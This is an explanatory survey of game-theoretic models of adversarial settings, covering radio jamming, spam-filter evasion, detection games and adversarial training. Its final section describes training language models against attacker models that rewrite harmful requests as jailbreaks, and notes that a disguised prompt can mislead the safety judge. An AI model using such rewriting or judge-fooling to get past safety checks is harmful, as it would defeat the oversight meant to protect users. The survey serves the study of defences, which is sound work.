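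In a zero-sum game, if both sides use fictitious play, the proportions in which they choose their actions converge to an equilibrium. In the two-channel example, suppose both start on channel A and choose A whenever there is a tie. After 100 slots, the transmitter has used A 41 times (33% at equilibrium) and the jammer has blocked it 68 times (67% at equilibrium). The transmitter has delivered an average of 0.63 units per slot, close to the equilibrium value of 0.67.

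The slot-by-slot behaviour, however, differs sharply from the equilibrium. The transmitter uses A in every slot from 79 to 97 and B in the slots that follow. A jammer that knew the method could predict each choice and block every packet. The guarantee therefore covers a jammer that learns in the same way, but not one that knows how the transmitter learns. Outside zero-sum games and a few other classes, fictitious play may also cycle forever.

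*Intelligent cognitive radio jamming* (2014), an early experiment, simulated a transmitter and a jammer that could each change both channel and power. Hopping and using power both reduced a player's payoff, so the game was not zero-sum and convergence was not guaranteed. Players that always chose the action that looked best got stuck on one action for long periods, so the main method chose actions at random, favouring those with higher expected payoffs. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, fictitious play then gave the jammer nearly the same payoff as the equilibrium strategy would have.

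The experiment also tested a method that uses only a player's own past payoffs, for radios that cannot sense the spectrum. The jammer did much better with fictitious play than with this method, even when its sensor missed some transmissions. The transmitter did about equally well with either method, apparently because its best strategy was already close to random hopping. The simulations ran for 10,000 steps, and the real radios used to set the parameters took about 1.3 seconds to sense the spectrum once. At that pace, 10,000 steps would take more than three and a half hours.

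### Limiting regret against any jammer

Adversarial bandit methods do not assume that the jammer learns in any particular way. A transmitter's regret is the difference between what the best single channel would have delivered over the whole period and what the transmitter delivered. To use these methods, the transmitter needs only the result of its own transmission in each slot. They keep regret low whatever the jammer does, provided the jammer cannot see the transmitter's current choice of channel.

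Exp3, a standard method, gives each channel a weight and picks one at random in each slot, mostly in proportion to the weights. It then divides the payoff by the probability of picking that channel and increases the channel's weight accordingly. The division compensates for trying some channels less often. With *n* channels, *T* slots and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected total regret is at most about 2.63√(T·n·ln n), which grows more slowly than *T*.

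In the two-channel example, the better of the two fixed channels delivers an average of at least 2/3 of a unit per slot, however often the jammer blocks each one. Exp3 is therefore guaranteed an average of at least 2/3 minus its regret per slot. With payoffs of up to 2, that regret is at most about 0.20 after 1,000 slots and 0.06 after 10,000, so the guaranteed average rises from about 0.47 to 0.60.

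A transmitter with low regret can still do poorly, because regret compares it only with always using the same channel. If a jammer blocks A and B in alternate slots, always using A delivers 1 unit per slot, but a transmitter that detected the pattern and avoided the jammer would deliver 1.5. Regret also doesn't account for how the jammer would have reacted to different behaviour. In the random-access example, a transmitter that sends just under 30% of the time deters the jammer. With no jamming, sending in every slot would have done better, so a regret-limiting method would make the transmitter send more often until the jammer returned. If both sides use such methods in a zero-sum game, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, although their probabilities at any moment may keep circling it.

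A user who knows more about the jammer can defend more precisely. In *Jamming Defense Against a Resource-Replenishing Adversary in Multi-channel Wireless Systems*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues derive the best worst-case hopping strategy against a jammer with a limited energy supply that may recharge. The user sees each attack, and knows the jammer's initial energy and how that energy changes. Under certain conditions on recharging, the user can plan as if the jammer attacked at random with the same odds in every round until its energy ran low.

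For example, suppose the user sends packets over two channels and loses one packet each time the jammer attacks the channel in use. An attack on channel 1 takes 2 units of energy and an attack on channel 2 takes 1, and the jammer has 3 units and cannot recharge. Under the formulas, the user picks channel 1 with probability 0.75, because an attack there uses up more of the jammer's energy. If the jammer attacks channel 2 and has 2 units left, the user picks each channel half the time. With 1 unit left, the jammer can't attack channel 1, so the user stays there. The user loses 0.75 packets on average, and no jammer that starts with 3 units can raise that average.

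### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits games in which conditions change with the players' actions, as they do when both sides move around. The learner must observe its own situation and payoff but doesn't need a model of the game. Q-learning, the method Perin and Badia used, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves the estimate a small step towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where *r* is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the weight on future payoffs. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

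Q-learning converges to the best policy if the probabilities and payoffs in each situation stay fixed and the learner keeps trying every action while shrinking its updates at a suitable rate. A jammer that is also learning violates the first condition, because the payoffs of the transmitter's actions change as the jammer does. When neither player in Perin and Badia's simulation could see the other, the receiver's payoff oscillated. The jammer found a good strategy first, and the receiver's payoff reached a low point after about 800,000 steps, before the receiver learned how to respond.

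Results against a jammer that does not learn can therefore be misleading. Perin and Badia trained a receiver against three jammers in the game with simultaneous moves and known positions, this time using a neural network to estimate the payoffs:

| Jammer | Receiver's payoff, moving up to one step | Receiver's payoff, moving up to two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Always moves towards the receiver | 0.18 | 0.67 |
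| Follows a partly random rule | 0.17 | 0.68 |

At one step, the receiver's payoff was about three times as high against the fixed-rule jammers as against the jammer that learned. At two steps it was more than five times as high, partly because the receiver could then move faster than the fixed-rule jammers.

Predictable receivers did badly too. In a test with noise and a longer road, where the payoff was data rate per unit of bandwidth, a receiver that learned got about 0.67 against a learning jammer, and one that moved at random got 0.24. A receiver that followed a sensible fixed rule, such as moving away when the jammer was closer to the access point, got 0.015, because the jammer learned the rule and trapped the receiver.

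One remedy is to build the opponent's choices into the estimates. In *Competing Mobile Network Game*, Gwon, Dastangoo and colleagues simulated two rival networks, each with its own transmitters and jammers, and compared three versions of Q-learning that do this. Minimax-Q estimates a payoff for every pair of actions, which requires observing the opponent's actions, and then plays the security strategy. In a zero-sum game, with enough exploration, its estimates converge to the equilibrium values even if the opponent is also learning. Nash-Q looks for an equilibrium using both sides' payoffs, so the learner must also know or infer the opponent's payoffs. Friend-or-foe Q-learning treats each other player as a partner or an enemy.

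Gwon and colleagues found that Minimax-Q worked better than Nash-Q against an aggressive opponent, and that friend-or-foe learning worked best when nodes had to decide without central control. They assumed that the radios sensed every channel's outcome correctly.

Learning by trial and error also takes time that a radio under attack may not have. Perin and Badia ran their basic simulations for 1.5 million steps and acknowledge that real devices could not make that many moves. They suggest training the strategy in advance and letting each device adjust it to local conditions. The device's performance then depends on how closely the jammer it meets resembles the one it trained against.

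## How is an attack on a classifier written as a game?

A radio trained against one jammer may later encounter a different one, and classifiers have the same problem. Developers train a spam filter on old mail, and spammers then rewrite their messages to get past it. Most machine learning assumes that future inputs will resemble the training examples, but attackers change their inputs in response to the classifier.

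*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models an attack on a classifier as a game between the classifier and an adversary. Such a game must specify what the attacker may change and the penalty for changing it, the defender's loss from each kind of mistake, and who moves first.

In this game the attacker, a spammer, can alter only its own malicious inputs. Changing a feature, such as a word in an email, has a cost, and each spam message that gets through brings a reward. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost change that fools the filter and makes that change only if the cost is less than the reward. In the experiments the defender's payoff is 1 for each email it sorts correctly and −1 for each spam message it lets through. Its payoff for blocking a legitimate email is −10, −100 or −1,000, because losing real mail is much worse than seeing some spam.

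The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a score according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a spam message is 3 points over the threshold. Adding "workshop" lowers its score by 1.5, "syllable" by 1.2 and "abstract" by 1, so the spammer needs all three words to get the message through. If each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1 and a delivered message raises it by 20, the spammer adds all three.

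Dalvi and colleagues then work out the filter's best response. For each message that arrives, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. A message padded with "workshop" and "syllable" now looks more suspicious, while one that the old filter would have blocked may look less suspicious, because a spammer who could have disguised it easily would have done so.

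They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. At the lowest penalty for blocking real mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

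The new filter is a best response and not part of an equilibrium, since it is built with exact knowledge of how the spammer alters messages, while the spammer does not know that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues considered seeking a Nash equilibrium but judged it impractical, because even five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to classify them. They also doubted that real spammers play optimally, as an equilibrium assumes.

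When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns, with the spammer adding words, play never settled. The added words became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's payoff alternated between two values.

### Who moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the defender the leader because a spammer can experiment with a filter before sending anything. The attacker then chooses how to change the data with full knowledge of the classifier. Some earlier models made the attacker the leader. Brückner and Scheffer object that the defender would then know how the data will change before committing to a classifier, and would only have to train on the changed data, which is an ordinary learning problem.

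The assumption that the attacker fully knows the classifier is also strong. Lowd and Meek had already called it unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider the model in which the defender moves first usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies do not publish full details of their defences, so they let both sides move at once.

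Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is sensible only if neither side sees the other's move, both know both cost functions, both minimise their own costs, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are two and each side picks a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. They prove that some games of this kind have a single equilibrium, after finding a flaw in an earlier proof. In these games, the two sides' costs are smooth and curved in a way that gives each side a single best response, so neither has to randomise, as with the radios that spread their power.

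When the defender leads, it has to anticipate the attacker's response. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, a message's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The model treats all senders as one player, which wants low scores but receives a penalty for each change proportional to the square of its size. In the simplest version, the senders' best response is to subtract *a* times each weight from the matching feature, where *a* is larger when the penalty is smaller. This lowers the message's score by *a* times the sum of the squared weights.

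With weights of 2 and 1 and *a* = 0.1, for example, every score falls by 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. Training compensates by requiring spam to score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5, which leaves both at least 1 point from the boundary after the shift. Larger weights also let the spammer lower the score more with each change, which is a reason to keep them small.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four mail collections and tested them on later mail. Their best Stackelberg model did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Against the simultaneous-move model, it did better in 16 and worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference. The test messages were real mail whose senders had never encountered these filters. The results therefore show how well each filter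 handles mail that changes over the years, but are weak evidence of how it would handle a spammer who probes it. On a collection that covered only three months, the game models had little advantage.

### A detection game

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, place no restriction on the form of the classifier. The defender observes how someone behaves and decides whether to flag that person as an attacker. The person is an attacker with probability *p* and otherwise a normal user, who behaves at random in a way both players know. The attacker picks a behaviour *v*, which earns it a reward R(v) even if the defender flags it. A flag costs the attacker c_d, and each false alarm costs the defender c_fa. The payoffs are

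U_A = R(v) − c_d if the defender flags *v*, and R(v) if not,

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of normal users the defender flags).

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users for each attacker, so the defender's payoff is measured per attack.

In an invented example, an attacker gains 2 from a weak attack or 4 from a strong one, and loses 3 if flagged. Half of all agents are attackers, and the defender loses 4 for each false alarm. Thirty percent of normal users look like weak attackers and none look like strong ones. The defender should always flag strong attacks, because doing so causes no false alarms. It is less clear whether to flag behaviour that looks like a weak attack, because some normal users would be flagged too.

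If the defender never flags weak-looking behaviour, the attacker always goes weak and earns 2. If the defender always flags it, the attacker goes strong and earns 4 − 3 = 1, so flagging weak-looking behaviour produces only false alarms. Neither rule is stable, so both sides mix. Suppose the defender flags everything suspicious one third of the time and only strong attacks otherwise, and the attacker goes weak 40% of the time. A weak attack then earns 2 − 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as a strong one, so the attacker is indifferent. The defender is indifferent too, because flagging weak-looking behaviour gains it 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 per attack and loses it 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 through false alarms. At this equilibrium, the attacker's payoff is 1 and the defender's is −1.4.

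The same numbers show how much the order of moves matters:

| Order of moves | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defender announces one fixed rule | −2 | 2 |
| Defender announces its probabilities | −1.4 | 1 |
| Both choose at once | −1.4 | 1 |
| Attacker announces one attack | −1 | 1 |

Moving first hurts the defender only if it must commit to a single rule. If it can choose among rules at random, it can announce the probabilities without loss, as the transmitter that hops between two channels can.

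As in random access, each side's probabilities depend mostly on what the other side stands to lose. If the defender's loss from a false alarm rises from 4 to 6, the defender still flags everything suspicious one third of the time, but the attacker attacks weakly 60% of the time instead of 40%. If that loss rises above 10, or if fewer than about 29% of agents are attackers, the defender never flags weak-looking behaviour and the attacker always attacks weakly.

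### Why thresholds are enough

With three behaviours (ordinary, weak and strong) there are eight possible classifiers, and with 20 behaviours there are more than a million. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only threshold classifiers, which flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is at or above a set level. If the 20 behaviours all have different rewards, there are only 21 threshold classifiers.

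The proof has three steps. First, both payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability that it flags each behaviour. Second, in equilibrium this probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises, since the attacker would otherwise switch to the behaviour that earns more and carries less risk. Third, the defender can produce any such set of probabilities by choosing randomly among thresholds. In the example, the defender flags weak attacks with probability 1/3 and strong ones with probability 1 by using the lower threshold one third of the time and the higher one otherwise.

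The classifier therefore has to rank behaviour by its value to the attacker. Many standard methods, such as logistic regression, fix the shape of the boundary between classes in advance, and Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this shape may not match the attacker's rewards.

In equilibrium, the defender picks each threshold, except the lowest and highest in use, with probability equal to the increase in reward from the threshold below, divided by c_d. When the defender flags a behaviour only some of the time, the attacker uses it with probability ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × (share of normal users who behave that way). The attacker hides among normal users by copying only their more profitable behaviour.

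Dritsoula and colleagues illustrate this with a target that can be attacked up to 100 times, where the attacker gains 1 from each attack. The attacker loses 120 if flagged, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. One agent in five is an attacker, and normal users access the target 20 times on average. According to the formulas, the attacker never attacks fewer than 23 times. The defender flags nobody 36% of the time, and otherwise picks a threshold from 24 to 100, each equally likely. The attacker then gets 23 on average whether it attacks 23 times or 100.

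Most of those thresholds are so high that they almost never flag anyone, which Dritsoula and colleagues call somewhat counter-intuitive. They keep the attacker from going straight to 100 attacks. By randomising, the defender also flags fewer than one in 200 normal users. The best single threshold, 32, would let the attacker make 31 attacks without being flagged, and the defender would lose about 33 per attack, compared with 25.5 at equilibrium.

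The game is not exactly zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But the attacker's choice does not affect the number of false alarms, so both sides have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore also a security strategy. In the small example, it guarantees the defender a payoff of at least −1.4 against any attacker, including an automated script that does not respond to incentives. This game therefore avoids the problem Brückner and Scheffer warn about, that a Nash strategy can fail badly against an opponent who does not play the equilibrium strategy.

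These results depend on the attacker keeping its reward even when it is flagged. Dritsoula and colleagues say this fits a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it, but not a spam filter, since nobody reads a blocked message. If a flagged attack in the small example earned nothing and carried no other penalty, the defender should flag both kinds of attack every time. It would lose 1.2 per attack to false alarms, compared with 2 if it let weak attacks through, and no mixture would do better. The model also has only one kind of attacker and the same penalty for every flagged attack, whereas a tax fine, for example, depends on the amount evaded.

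In another experiment, the defender can see both how often someone uses a valuable server and how many of that person's other connections fail. The defender's payoff rises when it starts to use the second measure, but much of the gain disappears once the attacker adapts.

### Evidence that accumulates

So far the defender has judged one behaviour at a time. In image forensics, which looks for signs of tampering, a defender may have to make a single decision from many measurements. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models this as a test between two hypotheses. A normal user produces *n* independent samples from a known distribution, like *n* tosses of a fair coin. An attacker chooses a different coin from an allowed set and tosses that instead. Some coins are worse for the attacker than others, for example because they serve its purpose less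 well.

The attacker's payoff is the probability that the defender misses it, minus a penalty for its coin. The defender's loss is the probability of missing an attacker plus the weighted probability of a false alarm. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that an equilibrium exists if the players can randomise. The defender can compare how probable the whole sequence is with and without an attacker, as the monitor in Li and colleagues' sensor network did, but here the number of samples is fixed.

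Yasodharan and Loiseau could not solve for the attacker's full strategy. They showed that, under their assumptions, as the number of tosses grows, the attacker's choice settles on the coin with the smallest penalty, and errors shrink exponentially at the same rate as if the defender had known from the start that the attacker would use that coin. In their first numerical example, the normal coin lands heads half the time and the attack coin with the smallest penalty lands heads 80% of the time. Each toss multiplies the error rate by about e^(−0.054), so 13 more tosses roughly halve it.

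The result fails if looking normal costs the attacker less than escaping detection is worth. In their second example, the lowest-cost coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the attacker can use any coin down to 60%, at a cost of three times the distance from 90%. Moving to 60% costs 0.9, which is less than the 1 that certain escape is worth. Any coin below about 73% also looks more like the normal coin than like the lowest-cost attack. The attacker therefore does not keep to the lowest-cost coin, and the error rate falls exponentially at only about 0.032 per sample instead of 0.111. After 100 samples, a defender who planned for the lowest-cost attack would expect an error rate on the order of one in 100,000, but the actual rate would be closer to 4%.

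### One attack on many defenders

Spammers rarely write a message for just one filter. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a game between several defenders, who each train a model, and one attacker, who sees all the models and makes a single set of changes to use against them all. The models predict a number instead of a class, as when an insurer estimates the size of a claim. The attacker wants each prediction to be close to a target it has chosen, and its loss includes a penalty proportional to the square of the size of its changes.

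In an invented example with one feature, the true value is 1, each model predicts exactly the value it sees, and the attacker wants a prediction of 3. The attacker's penalty for changing the value is twice the square of the change. Under the formula Tong and colleagues derive, the attacker raises the value to 1.67 against one defender, 2 against two and 2.67 against ten. The penalty is the same however many models the change fools, so each defender faces a stronger attack when more defenders use similar models.

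Each defender's choice of model therefore affects the attack that the others face. Tong and colleagues treat the defenders as playing a Nash game among themselves while all leading in a Stackelberg game against the attacker. The exact game is too hard to solve, so they replace each defender's loss with an upper bound. The resulting game has exactly one equilibrium in which all defenders use the same model, and a standard optimisation method finds it. In their experiments, these models were much more robust than ordinary regression. The uniqueness result is for the approximate game, however, and assumes that all defenders know how likely attacks are and how large a penalty the attacker faces for making changes.

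### Should the defender choose at random?

In the small detection game, randomising raises the defender's payoff from −2 to −1.4. Researchers have debated whether it also helps against adversarial examples, where the attacker can make only small changes to an image or message.

Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied a zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker who is penalised for changing the inputs. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, and that under mild conditions, for any fixed classifier, some randomised classifier does better. Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise. They showed that the value of the game then doesn't depend on who moves first, so approximate equilibria always exist.

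Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that choosing at random from a given set of classifiers can do better than any one of them. But with two classes, there is always a fixed classifier, possibly outside that set, that does at least as well as the random choice.

Another invented example shows why. A spammer can write a message in form A, which gets past only filter 1, or in form B, which gets past only filter 2. Each filter also blocks 4% of legitimate mail, with no overlap between the two.

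| Defender's rule | Spam that gets through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use filter 1, or filter 2 | 100% | 4% |
| Toss a coin for each message | 50% | 4% |
| Block what either filter blocks | 0% | 8% |
| Block only what both filters block | 100% | 0% |

Tossing a coin is better than using either filter alone. But its results are the average of the last two rows, so one of those fixed rules must be at least as good, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

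The detection game is consistent with this. In the spam example, form A is a best response to both fixed rules in the last two rows, so the spammer loses nothing by not knowing which one the defender has picked. In the detection game, the best response to one rule is a weak attack and the best response to the other is a strong one. An attacker who does not know the rule may therefore choose the wrong attack, which helps the defender. Randomising can therefore beat every fixed classifier when some attacks bring the attacker a larger gain or a larger penalty than others, as in both the detection game and Pinot and colleagues' game.

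Costs also matter in strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one, and is sometimes more accurate. It is never less accurate because a fixed classifier is a special case of a randomised one. To see how it can be more accurate, suppose that half of all loan applicants are qualified and have a certificate to prove it. The others can buy a fake for 60% of what the loan is worth to them. If the lender approves everyone with a certificate, all the unqualified applicants buy one, and only half the decisions are right. If it approves certificate holders slightly less than 60% of the time, a fake is not worth buying, and almost 80% of decisions are right. However, the lender then turns away just over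 two in five qualified applicants at random. The transmitter that deterred a jammer by sending slightly less than 30% of the time used the same method.

As in channel hopping, the defender has to keep each draw hidden. Suppose the defender in the detection game draws its rule once a day, and the attacker can learn that day's rule each morning by testing it from a throwaway account without penalty. The attacker then uses the weak attack on days when the defender flags only strong attacks and the strong attack on other days, and earns 1.67 on average instead of 1. With false alarms included, the defender loses 2.07 per attack, slightly more than the 2 it would lose by flagging only strong attacks every day. If the defender instead makes a new draw for each decision, the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from the test.

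## Does training a model against an attacker reach an equilibrium?

When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter take turns, the game never settled. Developers now train image classifiers through a similar exchange, called adversarial training. They attack the model, train it on the altered images, and repeat the process on the new version. They do this because nobody can directly calculate an equilibrium for a model with millions of parameters. They have since applied the method to language models, which write text in reply to a prompt.

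### Taking turns

Adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [max over η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + η), y)].

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. The loss L is higher when the classifier does worse. The attacker adds a change η, of size at most ε, to each input. The inner maximum is the loss that the strongest such attack causes for a given classifier. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses θ to make the average of that loss as small as possible.

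Training alternates between the attacker and the developer. The attacker takes a batch of training images and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the current classifier's loss fastest, cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats this perhaps ten times. The developer then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the classifier's performance on the altered images with their original labels. The attacker starts again on the next batch, this time against the updated classifier.

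At an equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the classifier would be a security strategy, meaning that no attack within the budget could raise its average loss above the equilibrium level, even one not tried during training. Real training gives a weaker guarantee because the attacker's search finds a good attack but not necessarily the strongest. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out that adversarial training protects only against the attacks that developers anticipated. They add that finding the exact maximum loss is NP-hard even when the model is a polynomial, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

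### A linear classifier that never settles

Taking turns can fail even when the attacker always finds the strongest attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). The classifier adds up weighted features, as Brückner and Scheffer's filter does, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Each feature's averages in the two classes are equal in size but opposite in sign. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if the size of its average is no more than ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the difference between the classes.

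Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker's most damaging response is to subtract 0.02 in the positive class and add 0.02 in the negative class, which changes the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. The retrained classifier therefore gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses its shift, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight turns positive again. The spammer's padding words went through the same cycle. Balcan and colleagues proved that if there are enough non-robust features like this one and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on these features and its weights never converge.

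Unlike the game of Pinot and colleagues, this one has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. At equilibrium the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that it averages zero in both classes. The feature then no longer helps the classifier, which gives it zero weight, so no other shift would help the attacker. As in random access, a player's equilibrium strategy removes the other side's reason to act rather than doing the most immediate harm. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

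They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features like the one above and one strong feature that is right 70% of the time and too large for the attacker to reverse. Adversarial training produced a classifier that was right on all unaltered inputs and on none once the attacker could alter them. Another classifier had the formula for the strongest attack directly in its objective, which makes the developer a Stackelberg leader who allows for the attacker's response. It was right about 70% of the time with or without an attack, so a robust classifier may be much less accurate than a non-robust one when nobody is attacking.

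On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the leader's method had about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and taking turns had about 20%. The classifier took five training steps per round in this comparison. With only one step, the two methods did about equally well, and taking turns became less accurate as the number of steps rose. Ordinary adversarial training also takes small steps, so the proof shows that taking turns can fail but is weak evidence that it usually does. There is also no formula for the strongest attack on a neural network, so the leader's method does not carry over to neural networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that the equilibrium results for adversarial training cover only simple models of this kind.

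### What the attacker should maximise

The loss creates a different problem. The developer wants to reduce the error rate, but each prediction is either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and gives the training method no direction to follow. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the error.

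Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this reasoning fails for the attacker, since raising a ceiling need not raise what lies beneath it. Suppose that there are ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can produce one of two results:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Classifier's answer |
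|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right |
| Attack B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which leaves the classifier unsure but correct, so training on such attacks gives no guarantee against attacks like B. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it changes smoothly enough for the attacker to optimise. The developer still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum, even though the attacker wants errors and the developer wants none.

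In the experiments, an image classifier sorted small pictures into ten classes while the attacker changed each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Under a standard ten-step attack, the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training, a decline known as robust overfitting. Training against the margin attacker peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. Under a stronger attack, the best results were 44.4% for ordinary adversarial training and 44.3% for training against the margin attacker. The margin attacker prevented most of the decline but did not raise the peak. It also worked well as a test of finished models. On nine leading robust classifiers, its estimates of accuracy under attack were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes longer to run.

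Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from the wrong surrogate loss. But *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* attributes it to non-robust features that the classifier memorises when developers reduce the learning rate late in training. Changing the attacker's objective would not stop the cycle in Balcan and colleagues' game. With only two classes, the attack that raises the loss most also raises the margin most, so the attacker would make the same moves.

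### Language models on both sides

An attack on a language model is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. Since an attacker can rewrite a prompt in countless ways, three recent projects train a second language model, or the same one in a second role, to do the rewriting. In each, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender replies, and a separate judge model assesses the result. Reinforcement learning then trains both roles on the judge's assessment. The harmless requests keep the defender from winning by refusing everything.

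*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which uses separate models for the two roles. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models and updates them one at a time.

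| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One model in both roles | Two models | Two models |
| Training | Both roles together | Both models together | One model at a time |
| Attacker's reward | Opposite of the defender's, plus bonuses | Defined separately | Opposite of the defender's, plus a bonus |
| Judge's task | Label each prompt and reply | Choose the better of two replies | Label each prompt and reply |
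| Equilibrium | Nash | Nash | Subgame-perfect Nash |

The bonuses reward the required format and, in Self-RedTeam, rewrites that keep the original intent. Wen and colleagues object to using one model for both roles because training them pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues reduce the conflict between the roles by scaling each role's rewards separately.

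### Why every prompt gets a safe reply at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of their game, the defender replies safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The judge gives each reply a reward between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores 0.

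The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward cannot be above −1. But the defender could refuse every prompt and get at least 0, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

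The argument assumes that every prompt has a safe reply, since otherwise the defender would have nothing better to switch to. It also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. If the attacker cannot write the prompt that draws an unsafe reply, the weakness can survive at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues treat their bonuses as limits on what each side may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. The limits also forbid the defender to refuse harmless requests, so the proof must replace its defender, which refuses everything, with one that answers harmless requests safely.

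A reply counts as safe if the judge rates it so, which makes the guarantee only as good as the judge. In the rewards that Liu and colleagues use for training, the defender gains *h* for a harmless reply and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *r* for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *r* for doing the opposite:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
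|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels prompt harmful | h + r | h − r | −h − r |
| Judge labels prompt harmless | h − r | h + r | −h + r |

The theorem requires every harmful answer to score below zero, which happens only if *h* is larger than *r*. If they are equal and the attacker disguises a harmful prompt well enough to mislead the judge, a harmful answer scores zero, the same as a refusal. Wen and colleagues prevent this by using the label of the original request, which the attacker cannot alter.

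The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the defender answers one prompt harmfully a fifth of the time, scoring −1, and usefully the rest of the time, scoring 0.5, for an average of 0.2. If the best reply to another prompt is a refusal worth 0, the attacker will always send that prompt instead of the first. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which some replies are unsafe. As Wen and colleagues observe, the theorem guarantees safety only on average.

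The guarantee does not cover usefulness. If the attacker always sends a prompt whose best reply is a refusal, a defender that refuses every prompt is also at equilibrium.

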